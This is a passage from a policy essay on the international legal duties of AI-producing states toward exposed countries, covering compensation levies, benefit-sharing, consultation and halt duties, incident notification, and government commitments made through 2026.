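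A 2024 Vermont law makes the companies behind the largest greenhouse gas emissions pay a share of what climate change costs the state. Frazier thinks a state could likewise charge AI companies part of the cost of recovering from cyberattacks or retraining workers. He admits it is a big assumption that anyone could trace a meaningful fraction of the attacks to AI. The legal basis for such laws is also uncertain, since the US Justice Department sued to stop Vermont's in May 2025.

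Frazier's model is attractive for exposed states because it would fund protection as well as compensation. Vermont, for example, planned to use part of its payments to prepare for future floods. But Vermont spends the money within its own borders, so Kenya would have to pass its own law and collect from companies that sell AI there, and those companies might leave rather than pay. The United States could more easily fund protection abroad by charging its developers and reserving part of the proceeds for that purpose. If those developers invested 400 billion dollars in a year, a 1% charge would raise 4 billion, which would pay for a lot of disease monitoring and hospital security.

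Benefit-sharing bases duties on the gains from AI rather than the damage it causes. Adan and colleagues combine redistribution of AI's economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes several ways to fund benefit-sharing, including pledges by companies to give away profits above a certain level, more development aid, and a global fund. It warns that some forms of sharing could create security risks. Giving a laboratory in Ghana computing power to study malaria is fairly safe, but it would be dangerous to give many laboratories a model that can design viruses.

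Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets AI's benefits. Either government might offer Kenya its models to keep Kenya from using the other's. The offer could be good for Kenya, but it would be a poor substitute for a duty because it would last only as long as the rivalry made it worthwhile to the government offering it.

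### Duties that don't involve paying

Even if a state contributed generously to all these funds, people could still be in danger. A state can reduce the danger most directly by making a company slow down or stop. Under the Commission's articles, an exposed state that has good reason to fear an activity can ask for consultations. While they last, the home state should, on request, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would go further by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to develop advanced AI.

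A temporary halt suits AI better than it suits a factory, because a model in training has no assembly-line workers or customers waiting for parts. A halt still costs money, and a rival may use the time to catch up, so how long it can reasonably last should depend on its purpose. Three weeks to repair a flaw that testers have found is much easier to justify than a halt with no stated purpose.

The duty to warn other countries also needs some adapting. The Commission was thinking of activities such as chemical plants, which usually threaten a few neighbours and take years to build. A leading AI model could endanger almost every country, and a company may replace it within six months, the time the articles allow for a reply. The United States also could not consult 190 governments separately before each release. It could send its assessments to an international body with the staff to read them,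 and deal directly with the few countries that faced a particular danger, such as those that relied on a vulnerable program to run their power grids.

A second problem is that the articles let a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets, and a government could claim this about nearly any test of a leading model. Sometimes it would be right, because a full account of how a model breaks into hospital computers would also show criminals how to do it. But Peru only needs to know which program is vulnerable and how to fix it, and the home state should at least provide that.

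After an incident, the articles require the home state to notify the affected country "without delay and by the most expeditious means". To do this, the government has to know about the incident, so it must require its companies to report them. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign victim, such as Australia after the Medicare breach. The response to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 suggests that governments can close such a gap quickly when they want to. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect them.

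The draft compute treaty would combine several of these duties. It would set up a hotline between leaders, require states to report evidence of dangerous AI development, and protect employees who report it. This protection would be especially useful to exposed states, because employees may be the only people who know about a danger and are willing to talk about it.

Exposed states also need tools to defend themselves. A model that finds security holes can help people repair them or exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. Before an American company releases such a model widely, it could let the people who maintain hospital software in Kenya use it under supervision for two months. The World Internet Conference makes a broader proposal for controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, which it compares to the technology-transfer rules in the world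 trade agreement on intellectual property. Control matters because attackers can also use a defensive tool that anyone can copy. Kenya would also need engineers with time to install the repairs.

### What governments had promised by the end of 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, is a good guide to what poorer countries wanted. It called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for them. It asked for a Global Fund on AI to finance infrastructure, mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology, and control over how companies use each country's data. It also wanted developing countries to take a real part in setting safety standards and to have the institutions to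 test AI systems themselves.

The statement doesn't mention liability, compensation or repair, but that doesn't show that developing countries have given up any claim. They may have judged that a request for computing power was more likely to succeed than a demand for damages, or that poverty is a more urgent problem than rogue agents. Some of their requests, particularly for the ability to test systems, would also protect people. Others might make people less safe. For example, the South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI, which would make its members less dependent on foreign companies but could also put dangerous models within reach of criminals.

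US President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Careful audits could make people in Peru safer. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it is closer to companies promising to behave well than to a state accepting a duty.

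Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would benefit everyone. But it connects only the two largest producers, so Kenya would learn of an incident only if one of them decided to tell it.

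The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. States that join it must make remedies available to people whose human rights an AI system has violated. It doesn't oblige a producing state to compensate another country for damage, and it largely exempts national security.

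No government is known to have accepted a duty to repair harm that its country's AI does abroad. The history of climate negotiations suggests that this won't change soon. When governments recognised "loss and damage" from climate change in the 2015 Paris agreement, they also adopted a decision saying that this gave no basis for liability or compensation. Seven years later they agreed to set up a fund for loss and damage, and rich countries paid in without admitting that they owed anything. AI-producing states might accept a fund for exposed countries on the same terms. Victims would get some help, but if a state stopped contributing, they couldn't claim that it had broken an obligation.

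A state that refuses to accept a special duty for AI still has the general duty to prevent harm abroad. If it fails to take proper care and serious damage follows in another country, it already owes reparation under customary law, at least where the damage is physical. How much care AI requires is unsettled, but exposed states could seek an opinion from the ICJ. The court's climate opinion began with a campaign by law students in the Pacific, which Vanuatu's government took up and brought to the General Assembly. A majority there can request an opinion even if the United States and China object, and nearly all member states lack a leading AI developer. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but Peru could cite it the next time an AI-producing state claimed that the duty to prevent harm covers only pollution.
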